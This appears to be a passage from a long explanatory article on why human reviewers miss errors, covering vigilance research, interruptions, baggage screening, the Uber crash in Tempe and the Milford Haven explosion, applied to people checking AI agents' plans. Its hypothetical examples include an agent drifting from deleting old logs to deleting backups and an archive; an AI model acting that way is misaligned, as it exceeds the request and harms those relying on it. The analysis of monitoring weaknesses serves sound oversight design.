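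People also differ in capacity without any added load. In *Working memory capacity and emotion regulation strategies* (2026), Xu, Qi and colleagues measured the capacity K of 66 young adults with coloured squares. The participants also did a task in which they responded to arrows unless a signal told them to stop. People respond more slowly when they know that a stop signal might come, and the researchers used the size of this slowdown to measure proactive control. The slowdown averaged 150 milliseconds and was larger in people with higher capacity. The correlation was 0.29, which means capacity accounted for about 8% of the differences in slowdown between people. Capacity had no detectable relation to reactive control, measured by how quickly participants could stop once the signal came.

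### Anxiety has a less clear effect

A stressed reviewer might also stop planning. Yang, Miskovich and Larson (2018), in *State Anxiety Impairs Proactive but Enhances Reactive Control*, gave 61 students the AX-CPT in blocks where a red border meant that an electric shock to the ankle might come at any time and a blue border meant that none would. Under threat, students made slightly more errors on BX trials (0.27 standard deviations), which fits a loss of proactive control. But errors on AY trials did not fall significantly, and errors on BY trials rose by 0.35 standard deviations. Since BY trials involve no lure, the result fits a general loss of accuracy after B cues as well as it fits a shift from proactive to reactive control.

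The same students also did a Stroop task in which the word and its colour matched 70% of the time. Under threat, they made fewer errors on the rare mismatches (by 0.39 standard deviations) and were no slower on them. Yang and colleagues conclude that anxiety weakens proactive control and strengthens reactive control. The Stroop result suggests that anxious people can be good at catching a visible conflict. However, the change in a student's performance under threat on one task did not reliably predict the change on the other.

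Evidence from outside this framework supports the part about memory. A 2016 meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas found that acute stress impairs working memory on average. By impairing working memory, stress could plausibly make people prepare less, but the finding doesn't show that every stressed person switches to reactive control.

### A reactive task did not make people reactive afterwards

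The complaint about constant stimulation implies that reacting becomes a habit, at least for a while. Alzahabi, Hussey and Ward (2022) tested a short-term version of this idea in *The influence of context representations on cognitive control states*. Their 48 students saw pairs such as "2G" and had to classify either the number or the letter. In one version of the task, an instruction told them which to classify about 1.7 seconds before the pair appeared. In the other, the instruction appeared with the pair, so students could only react. They did the AX-CPT after each version.

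The students did not become more reactive after the version without preparation. The response-time data were about nine times as likely if the earlier task had no effect as if it had one. The error data favoured neither possibility. An earlier pilot comparing long and short preparation times also found no difference.

Alzahabi and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis of the main experiment, which makes the null result more credible. The test was still limited, because each version had only 96 trials, far short of a working day of messages, and switching between two tasks may itself encourage people to prepare. But the experiment does not support the idea that a period of only reacting carries over into the next task.

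### Reactive control is not "System 1"

Proactive and reactive control are both ways of making behaviour follow a goal, and they differ in when the goal becomes active. This distinction is separate from the popular one between a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", so reactive control is not the same as System 1.

When Gonthier and colleagues added trials that required no response, students relied less on preparation and became 137 milliseconds slower on BX trials. In the first experiment, students became faster on these trials after training in preparation. A reviewer who has worked out in advance exactly what to reject may reject a bad step in a second. A reviewer who notices nothing until an alarm sounds is reacting, even if they then spend an hour reasoning carefully about the cause.

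Psychologists also disagree about whether proactive and reactive control are opposite ends of one scale or separate abilities. *Toward a formal theory of proactivity* lists this among the framework's open questions. If the two are separate, someone can lose one without gaining the other. An overloaded reviewer might then neither keep the goal in mind nor recall it when something odd appears. The behavioural index can't show this because it combines both kinds of error in one number.

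### The cost of picking up a task again

Unlike load, which takes up memory while a person works, an interruption takes the person away from the work. Experimenters study interruptions using tasks with steps in a fixed order. One task, UNRAVEL, has seven steps, one for each letter of its name. *Explaining the Validity of the ASVAB for Job-Relevant Multitasking Performance* describes how a new item appears at each step and the person answers one question about it, such as whether a character is underlined or in italics, and then whether a letter is near the start of the alphabet. After the seventh step, the sequence repeats. The screen doesn't show which question comes next, so the person has to remember.

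Researchers distinguish sequence errors, in which a person skips or repeats a step and so answers the wrong question, from non-sequence errors, in which the person answers the right question wrongly. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick found in 2014 that interruptions of only a few seconds caused more sequence errors. Non-sequence errors usually stay as frequent in such studies, which suggests that people lose their place but not their general ability to do the task.

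According to a theory called memory for goals, each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal guides what a person does. Attending to a goal raises its activation, which then fades while the person does something else. To resume a task, the person has to make its goal more active than competing goals. This takes time, and the person sometimes recalls the wrong step. Cues, such as a cursor left at the right place, can help.

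If goals fade, longer interruptions should disrupt work more. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* cites several studies in which people took longer to resume and made more errors after long interruptions than after short ones. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people made sequence errors 22.3% of the time after long interruptions and 6.8% of the time after short ones. The difference did not depend on whether they had an acronym to help them remember the steps. Evidently, people can know the order of a procedure well and still forget which step they just did.

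In a 2015 experiment by Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, phone notifications made people worse at a demanding attention task even though they did not pick up the phone.

### Frequent interruptions can make people plan, but for the interruption

*Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complicated result than the simple prediction that more interruptions make people more reactive. In the study, 89 students answered five questions in a fixed order about a number on a screen, such as what colour it was and whether it was odd or even. Sometimes ten letters replaced the number, and the student had to classify each as a vowel or a consonant before resuming. The analysis included only interruptions that lasted between 5 and 10 seconds.

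Four groups of students were interrupted over 96 tasks. The least interrupted group had 24 interruptions and the most interrupted had 214. The other two had 72 each, but one group was interrupted three times per task in a quarter of the tasks, and the other once per task in three quarters of them.

The design tests two competing predictions. According to the memory for goals theory, frequent interruptions make people retrieve the task's goals more often, which should strengthen the goals and improve performance on all tasks. According to the dual mechanisms of control theory, people who expect interruptions prepare for them, which should help them resume the task but slow them down when no interruption comes.

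| | 24 interruptions | 214 interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first step after an interruption | 2.34 s | 1.68 s |
| Sequence errors after an interruption | 13.7% | 4% |
| Time per step in tasks without interruption | 1.05 s | 1.46 s |

The results match the prediction about preparation. Students with the most interruptions resumed faster and lost their place less often, but they took 39% longer per step in uninterrupted tasks. Sequence errors in those tasks stayed below 1% in every group. The slowdown appeared only when interruptions were very frequent, and not in the groups with 72 interruptions.

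Practice might explain part of this, because the most interrupted students had about nine times as many chances to practise resuming and fewer uninterrupted tasks to practise on. To account for this, Radović and colleagues also compared the groups over equal numbers of tasks. They attribute the overall pattern to a change of strategy.

If this interpretation is right, these students kept planning despite constant interruption, but they planned for the next interruption, perhaps by making a mental note of each step, and the work itself went more slowly. Even after they adapted, a step after an interruption still took 1.68 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for an ordinary step in the least interrupted group.

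Other studies have found that people perform worse when interruptions are more frequent. Radović and colleagues describe an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which people solved problems about warehouses and production. They took longer and made more errors with twelve interruptions per problem than with four. In an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues, the chance of a medication error rose with each additional interruption. Monk, however, found that people resumed their task faster when interruptions came every 10 seconds than every 30.

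The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Monk timed how long people took to resume, where preparation helps, while Speier and colleagues measured the whole job. The type of work may matter too. A student who only has to remember that the next question is "odd or even?" has less to recover than someone halfway through comparing warehouse costs, who has to reconstruct several figures. Reviewing an unfamiliar plan is more like the warehouse problem, so the improvement in Radović's students may not predict what would happen to a reviewer. The medication study is closer to real work, but a hectic ward could produce both more interruptions and more errors, even if the interruptions did no harm.

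### Does heavy media use change people lastingly?

All of these experiments are short, so they show what happens to people during or soon after load, threat or interruption. They can't establish the effects of ten years of phones and open browser tabs.

The best-known evidence on media multitasking and attention comes from a 2009 study by Ophir, Nass and Wagner, which compared people who often used several media at once with people who seldom did. The heavy multitaskers were more easily distracted by irrelevant information and worse at switching between tasks. Later replications found weaker effects. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein pooled the available studies in 2017 and found a small association between media multitasking and distractibility, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

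Even a strong association between heavy media use and distractibility would not show which causes the other. Heavy media use might make people distractible, or distractible people might be more likely to pick up a phone while watching television. A third trait could also produce both. People who crave stimulation, for example, may use more media and also dislike dull laboratory tasks. Alzahabi and colleagues gave their students questionnaires on both media use and sensation seeking because earlier research had linked each to task-switching performance.

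Measuring more people once would give a more precise estimate of the association, but would not settle the direction of causation. Researchers could measure people's control before their media habits change and then follow them for years, which would at least show which came first. Randomly assigning people to heavier or lighter use would be better still, but few would keep to their assignment for long enough.

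The experiments on control also suggest that a reactive test result may be temporary. Gonthier and colleagues shifted students toward planning or toward reacting with a few instructions or a change in the mix of trials. If someone's errors can change that much between two sessions, a single reactive score is weak evidence of how years of media use have affected them.

### What a reactive reviewer would miss

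Reactive control is sometimes the sensible choice. Keeping a goal active uses up working memory, and that effort is wasted if nothing happens that requires it. *Toward a formal theory of proactivity* summarises evidence that people use proactive control more when it brings a greater benefit, such as a reward, and less when it is harder, for example because their working memory is already full. *Age-related decline in cognitive control* describes reactive control as the mode for situations where anticipating the next event is not the most efficient approach. If a machine reliably sounds an alarm before anything harmful happens, a reviewer who waits for the alarm and then thinks hard is using their attention well.

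None of the experiments above had people reviewing a machine's decisions, so applying them to review is an inference. The AX-CPT suggests that reviewers could make two kinds of mistake. A BX error would be approving a familiar command in the wrong setting. A reactive reviewer who has safely approved "Delete old-logs" many times may approve it again before recalling that the agent is now on the live server. An AY error would come from preparation. A reviewer who sees the heading "weekly clean-up" may get ready to approve and click before noticing that this week's list includes the customer database. Telling reviewers to plan ahead could therefore reduce BX errors but increase AY errors, as training did in the third experiment by Gonthier and colleagues.

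Real review also differs from the AX-CPT because the test always shows a probe that requires a response, while many errors in a plan come with no such cue. If an agent proposes to migrate a database without making a backup, no step on the screen looks wrong, because the error is a missing step. A reviewer who already has in mind that there must be a backup can look for it, but one who only reacts to what is on the screen has no cue to do so.

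Slow drift from the goal is hard to catch for a similar reason. Suppose the agent deletes old logs, then old copies of logs, then old backups, and then the archive. Each step is similar to the last, so a reviewer who compares only those two may approve them all. To see that deleting the archive is out of bounds, the reviewer has to compare it with the original request, which someone who is only reacting has no particular reason to recall. The same reviewer might well catch a payment with three extra zeros, because noticing it doesn't require remembering the goal.

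A checklist can give a reviewer something to react to when something is missing. If the screen shows the question "Which step makes the backup?", the reviewer has to look for that step, and the unanswered question is still there after an interruption. Showing the original request beside each step similarly helps the reviewer notice when the steps drift from it. But a checklist covers only the omissions its author thought of, so the reviewer has to think of any others without a prompt.

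## Watching for rare failures: radar screens, baggage scanners and a test car in Tempe

Reviewers also miss errors when almost nothing happens. Someone who watches a screen for an event that comes a few times an hour has little to remember and few messages to answer, yet tends to catch fewer events as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. It is a particular problem for people on the loop, because they have less to do as the machine improves.

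Research on watching for rare signals began with a problem in the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on tank crews and similar teams, the observers missed more and more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift.

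### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth put one person at a time in front of a blank dial. A 6-inch pointer moved round it in small, regular steps, like the second hand of a clock. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person had to press a key. io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, in a session that usually lasted two hours. At one step per second, there were 1,800 steps in each half-hour, and about one in 150 was a double jump.

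A double jump is easy to see for anyone paying attention, but detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Other researchers later found the same pattern in many tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a review in which the decline was usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

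Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to the review article *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The telephone call's effect is surprising because interruptions make people lose their place in work with ordered steps, but watching a clock involves no such sequence. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched for double steps while pressing buttons in response to occasional flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. A phone call might therefore help someone watching a quiet display but hinder someone halfway through checking a plan.

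A double jump is also gone in a moment, so a watcher who misses it can't go back and check. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view, as a wrong figure in a written report does. The clock is therefore a better model for watching a machine act in real time than for reading its finished work, although a reader who skips a page can still miss an error.

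### Do watchers see less, or demand more?

If a watcher catches fewer signals after an hour, either their sensitivity (d′) has fallen or their criterion has become stricter. Feedback or a reminder of how often signals occur may help a watcher who has become reluctant to report, but one who can no longer tell signals from non-signals needs a rest or a better display.

Two teams applied signal detection theory to the question in 1963 and reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal but did not lose sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose volunteers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

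In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that the answer depends on the task. He had people listen to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In one version each sound was a burst of noise, and listeners had to report the few that contained a tone, which they could judge from the sound alone. In the other version every sound was a tone, and listeners had to report those that were slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness.

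Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, which suggests that the listeners became more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only when they had to remember the standard and the sounds came at the faster rate. A second experiment, with pairs of lights, supported the finding about memory. Sensitivity fell when both lights dimmed together, so that viewers had to compare them with earlier flashes, but not when only one dimmed and viewers could compare it with the other.

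By this account, a person who checks a payment every two seconds against a remembered limit is in the worst position. Showing the limit on the screen would turn this into the easier kind of task.

The division soon looked too simple. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from studies published between 1980 and 1992 and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many tasks outside the combination Parasuraman had identified as worst. The median effect size was 0.55, a moderate loss.

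Much of that loss may come from how d′ is calculated. Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 3.5 while the criterion c rises from 1.0 to 1.5 during the session. The hit rate falls from 77% to 60%. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 0.3% to 0.06%, but with 100 non-signals per block, the researcher will most likely count no false alarms in either block. The researcher then enters 0.5% for both, using the usual half-case correction. The calculated d′ drops from about 3.3 to 2.8, although the watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

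Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016 and tested it with a task that produced more false alarms. People watched words appear and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical and methodological faults, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that it overlooked large parts of the older literature.

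In newer experiments, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, while a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. If people have lapses, moments when they stop attending altogether, they miss even the most obvious signals, so the top of the curve drops below 100%. When sensitivity is calculated from H and F alone, lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity.

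McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared how 99 young adults performed in the first and last blocks of a vigilance task. They found a shift in response criterion, a loss of sensitivity and more lapses of attention. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the same method to data from 553 people on a different task, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

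The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a harder test of the same idea. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in moving visual noise 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to bring out a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence that participants' criterion became stricter and their lapses more frequent, but that their sensitivity did not fall. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had found a loss of sensitivity, and they attributed that finding to a badly specified model.

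Lapses don't account for everything either. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) required a response to every image so they could count how often people failed to respond. These omissions increased, but they did not cause the change in criterion. The criterion rose by about 0.07 in each five-minute block, while d′ showed no detectable change.

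Most of the recent evidence therefore favours stricter criteria and occasional lapses over a gradual loss of the ability to see. Such a loss is still possible in some tasks, because all four studies used simple displays and a test that detects no change in d′ can't exclude a small one.

### Resources, wandering minds and better things to do

The oldest of the current explanations, resource theory, is that attention draws on a limited supply, which continuous use depletes faster than the watcher can restore it. This explains why fast tasks that load memory are the hardest to sustain. It explains the speed of recovery less well, because it isn't obvious how a telephone call, which also takes attention, would restore the supply. The theory also has difficulty explaining the finding that people lapse and become stricter without losing sensitivity, since a watcher short of resources should be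 worse at telling signals from noise.

According to the mindlessness theory, monotonous tasks become automatic, and people stop thinking about what they are doing. Mind-wandering accounts are similar but emphasize that people start thinking about something else. Both predict lapses, which the curve-fitting studies found. They explain less well why detection also declines in complex, engaging tasks, which nobody performs automatically.

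Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015. In their resource-control theory, the amount of attention available stays the same, but people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. A phone call could help by restoring that control.

The opportunity-cost model, which Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013, treats the decline as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. The mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with the value of doing something else. After half an hour of watching a pointer, most other activities seem more worthwhile. Feedback might help by making the task more rewarding, but it also tells people what they have missed, so its success isn't evidence for this theory over others. Mackworth urged people to concentrate and their performance didn't improve, which shows that telling people a task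 is important isn't always enough to change the comparison.

A simpler idea explains why watchers become stricter, which none of these theories does directly. People begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then learn the true rate and report less often. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. Volunteers reported too many signals at first, then their rate of reporting fell towards the actual rate of signals. If he is right, part of the vigilance decrement is sensible learning, although the watcher still misses more signals.

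The explanations can all be partly right. A watcher might learn that signals are rare, become more willing to ignore doubtful ones, and also let their mind wander.

### Is perfect attention impossible?

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further than any of these theories and argue that perfect vigilance, which they define as absolute and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is theoretically impossible for humans. Part of their case is that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that brain networks active during rest and daydreaming appear to serve necessary functions, such as consolidating memories. Goals also fade unless people refresh them, which briefly takes attention away from the task.

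Elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than most people, and experienced meditators report less mind-wandering, but both groups still show lapses when examined closely. Drugs such as modafinil reduce the decline in vigilance over time but don't eliminate it. Trained lifeguards, whatever their experience, detect significantly fewer drowning swimmers within 10 minutes of continuous watching.

This evidence supports the claim that everyone lapses sometimes, but a single gap of a tenth of a second would be enough to make that claim literally true. Such a gap would hardly matter to a driver who can see a pedestrian for five seconds. If attention peaks four to eight times a second, as in one of the cited rhythms, the driver has 20 to 40 chances to notice. The gaps that matter for safety last seconds or minutes, and rhythms within a second can't show how common those are.

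The evidence from soldiers and lifeguards is more relevant to such gaps, but it can't establish impossibility either. It shows that performance declines on average, and that researchers who look closely at exceptional performers find fluctuations. Sharpe and Tyndall collected no new data, and some of their citations are weak. For example, they cite two works to support their claim that security researchers have begun to quantify how often operators should rotate, but one of them, *Balancing human rights and the use of artificial intelligence in border security in Africa*, appears from its title to be about a different subject.

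Sharpe and Tyndall's practical advice rests only on the modest version of the claim, that trained and motivated people lapse often enough to matter. If they do, nobody should design a dangerous system that depends on one person never lapsing. Sharpe and Tyndall recommend giving continuous monitoring to machines and keeping people for judgements that depend on context, such as telling a swimmer who is holding their breath from one who is drowning. This helps with drowning, but someone still has to notice when the drowning detector fails, and if it seldom fails, that person is again watching for a rare event. Sharpe and Tyndall acknowledge that removing people completely would leave a system vulnerable to failures of the automation.

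### When targets are rare, people stop looking sooner

Besides time on watch, rarity makes people miss more targets, even when they view one picture at a time and at their own pace.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers a simplified version of a baggage screener's job. Each picture contained several overlapping objects on a noisy background, and the volunteer had to say whether one of them was a tool. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but the volunteers had learned that "no" was nearly always the right answer and gave it more quickly, often before they would have had time to find a tool.

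Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Part of it is what signal detection theory recommends. The best criterion is to flag an item only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the prevalence. If the two mistakes are equally costly, β is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. By this rule, the reviewer with a d′ of 2.2 from the earlier example would catch 86% of errors at 50% prevalence, against one or two in ten at 1%. Wolfe's volunteers went from 93% to 70%, a much smaller drop. Their behaviour is a reasonable response to rare targets if misses don't matter much. It is dangerous at an airport because a missed bomb costs vastly more than a needless bag search, and the screener's habits come from the frequency of bombs, not from the cost of missing one.

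Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned whether the volunteers had failed to see the tools. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many volunteers had apparently pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the target a moment too late, much like the students in the AX-CPT who pressed "target" before recalling the cue. But in 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that with pictures more like real X-rays of luggage, a substantial prevalence effect remained even when people could correct themselves. Letting people change an answer helps when they pressed the wrong key, but not when they stopped searching too early.

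### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports can make weapons appear more often on baggage scanners by adding false ones. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if they flagged it, or that they missed one if they let the bag through. This gives the screener practice and feedback, and it gives the employer an estimate of the hit rate, which real weapons are far too rare to provide.

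Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and a screener checks 200 bags an hour. The screener would encounter a real weapon about once every 500 working hours, and would usually get no feedback after missing it. If the software plants a threat in one bag in 50, the screener would encounter four planted threats an hour.

There are good reasons to expect this to help. Mackworth's watchers did better with feedback, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test. The most direct evidence comes from a 2007 series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. Several attempts to make volunteers adopt a better criterion failed, but a schedule of short retraining periods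 with common targets and full feedback worked. Volunteers kept a good criterion during the following stretch, when targets were rare and they received no feedback.

This supports the principle more than it supports the usual practice, because the retraining came in concentrated bursts, whereas threat image projection scatters single threats through ordinary work. One planted threat in 50 bags is a rate of 2%, close to the 1% at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets. Concentrated practice may therefore help screeners more than the same number of planted images spread over a shift.

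Planting artificial threats has other limits. Screeners might learn to recognize the images, for example by an unnatural edge around the gun, and then their scores would overstate how well they find real threats. The software also tests screeners only on the threats in its library. And planting works mainly by making screeners more willing to call a bag suspicious, so they will probably search more harmless bags, which the airport has to be willing to pay for.

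The same method could work for people who check an AI's decisions, with known errors in place of weapons. A missed gun can't hurt anyone in baggage screening because it exists only on the screen, but AI review would need a safeguard to ensure that a planted order to delete a database never reaches the database.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

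The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator:

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at a little over 40 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
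| 5.6 seconds | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Keeps changing the classification, and with each change discards the track record it needs to predict the object's path | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 seconds | Registers that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for 1 second | |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | |
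| 0.02 seconds | | Takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. In signal detection terms, they had given the machine a strict criterion and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

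The operator had looked down towards the console for about a third of the drive. Her phone had been streaming a television show, although Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. She told investigators she had been looking at the self-driving system's display, but the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres a second, and a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 65 metres to stop. To stop in time, the operator would have had to see Herzberg about 3.4 seconds before impact. The radar detected Herzberg earlier than that, but a person might not have seen her so soon at night. Even late braking would have reduced the force of the collision.

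Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a computer. It then gave both jobs to a single operator. A colleague in the passenger seat could also have watched the road, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch a show. Nobody can know whether a second person would have saved Herzberg, but the change removed the only other check inside the car. The camera that recorded the operator's glances could have been a check too, but the NTSB found that supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

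The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It found that Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of complacency or taken effective measures against it. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

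The word "complacency" describes a different failure from the one in Mackworth's experiments. His watchers sat in front of the clock and still missed double jumps. The operator in Tempe was not looking at the road, so her sensitivity and criterion can't explain what she missed. Boredom may have contributed to both failures, and the car's reliable driving may have encouraged her to look away. A single crash can't show that it did, because we don't know how she would have behaved in a less reliable car.

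### Bainbridge's ironies and the partly automated car

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the operator's position 35 years before the crash. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to monitor the automation. That person must also do whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Citing vigilance research, she argued that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

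She also argued that operators who seldom control a process by hand get worse at it, but have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice on the job. The Tempe case fits her argument about monitoring better than her argument about skill, since pressing the brake would have required no special expertise.

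Laboratory experiments allow comparisons that a single crash doesn't. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people supervise an automated engine display in a flight simulation while they also steered and managed fuel. The automation failed once. People detected this failure less often than they detected the same malfunction when controlling the engines by hand, and they were more likely to detect it in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last 10. People who watched only the engine display detected the failure equally well early and late, so the decline seems to require either a very dull task or competing work. The single operator in Tempe had some of both, since the job involved watching the road and recording events.

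In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people caught far more automation failures when the automation alternated between periods of high and low reliability than when its reliability stayed constant. Constant reliability, which engineers normally want, gave people less reason to check.

Studies of ordinary drivers have had similar results. Partly automated cars keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American insurers, lent cars to 20 drivers. After a month with a system that steered within the lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands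 off the wheel, than at the start. The study followed the same people over time, so the change can't be due to careless drivers choosing automation more often. But the sample was small, and the researchers measured what drivers did with their eyes and hands, not how many hazards they missed.

Manufacturers try to prevent this by monitoring the driver. In another study by the institute, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention when it detected no hand on the wheel, and the reminders became more insistent if they didn't respond. Over the weeks, the drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things, but they set off fewer of the insistent reminders because they had learned how soon a reminder would come and what would silence it.

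## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994 and limits on alarm rates

The operator in Tempe got no warning until 0.2 seconds before the crash. In a control room, one large fault may instead set off more warnings than anyone can read. This happened at a Welsh oil refinery in 1994, and engineers have since agreed on numerical limits on how many alarms one person should get.

### Five hours at the refinery

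On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, traced the release to the outlet valve of a vessel that separates butane from petrol. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, and could then leave only through the pressure relief pipes to the flare, a stack that burns off unwanted gas. The drum that collects stray liquid before the flare overfilled, and liquid surged into an outlet pipe that could not withstand it.

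In the 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each operator would have had 4.7 seconds per alarm.

At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads about nine words in 2.3 seconds, roughly the text of one alarm, but an operator has to do more than read it. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, lists what each alarm requires of an operator: notice it, understand its cause and seriousness, know what to do next and in what order, have time to do it, and know when the situation is back to normal. In a later simulation, experienced operators took at least 19 seconds per alarm. At 19 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven would have dealt with about 68 of the 275.

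They also had little help in choosing which 68. HSE found that 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many only gave information.

According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control panel graphics did not give the operators the process overview they needed. Operators could see a high level in one place and a high pressure in another, and could try to correct each, but no screen showed the flows into and out of the whole unit together. Such a screen would have shown more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it, which can't continue for long if the outlet is open. Without it, the operators had to collect figures from several displays and compare them in working memory while new alarms arrived. They treated the symptoms one at a time, and the valve stayed shut. HSE later recommended that displays include this kind of balance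 between inflow and outflow.

The alarms were only part of the cause. HSE also criticised poor maintenance of instruments, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours, so the operators had time to stop the unit long before the last 10.7 minutes. A firm rule about when to shut down might have prevented the explosion even if nobody had found the faulty valve.

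### How one fault becomes a flood

Designers have often given each measurement its own alarm, which Stanton and colleagues call a "one measurement - one indication" philosophy in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. If a valve sticks, the level behind it rises, then the pressure, then the flow through the relief pipes, and each sets off an alarm when it crosses its limit. The operator gets many messages about one fault, and the one that would identify it may be missing.

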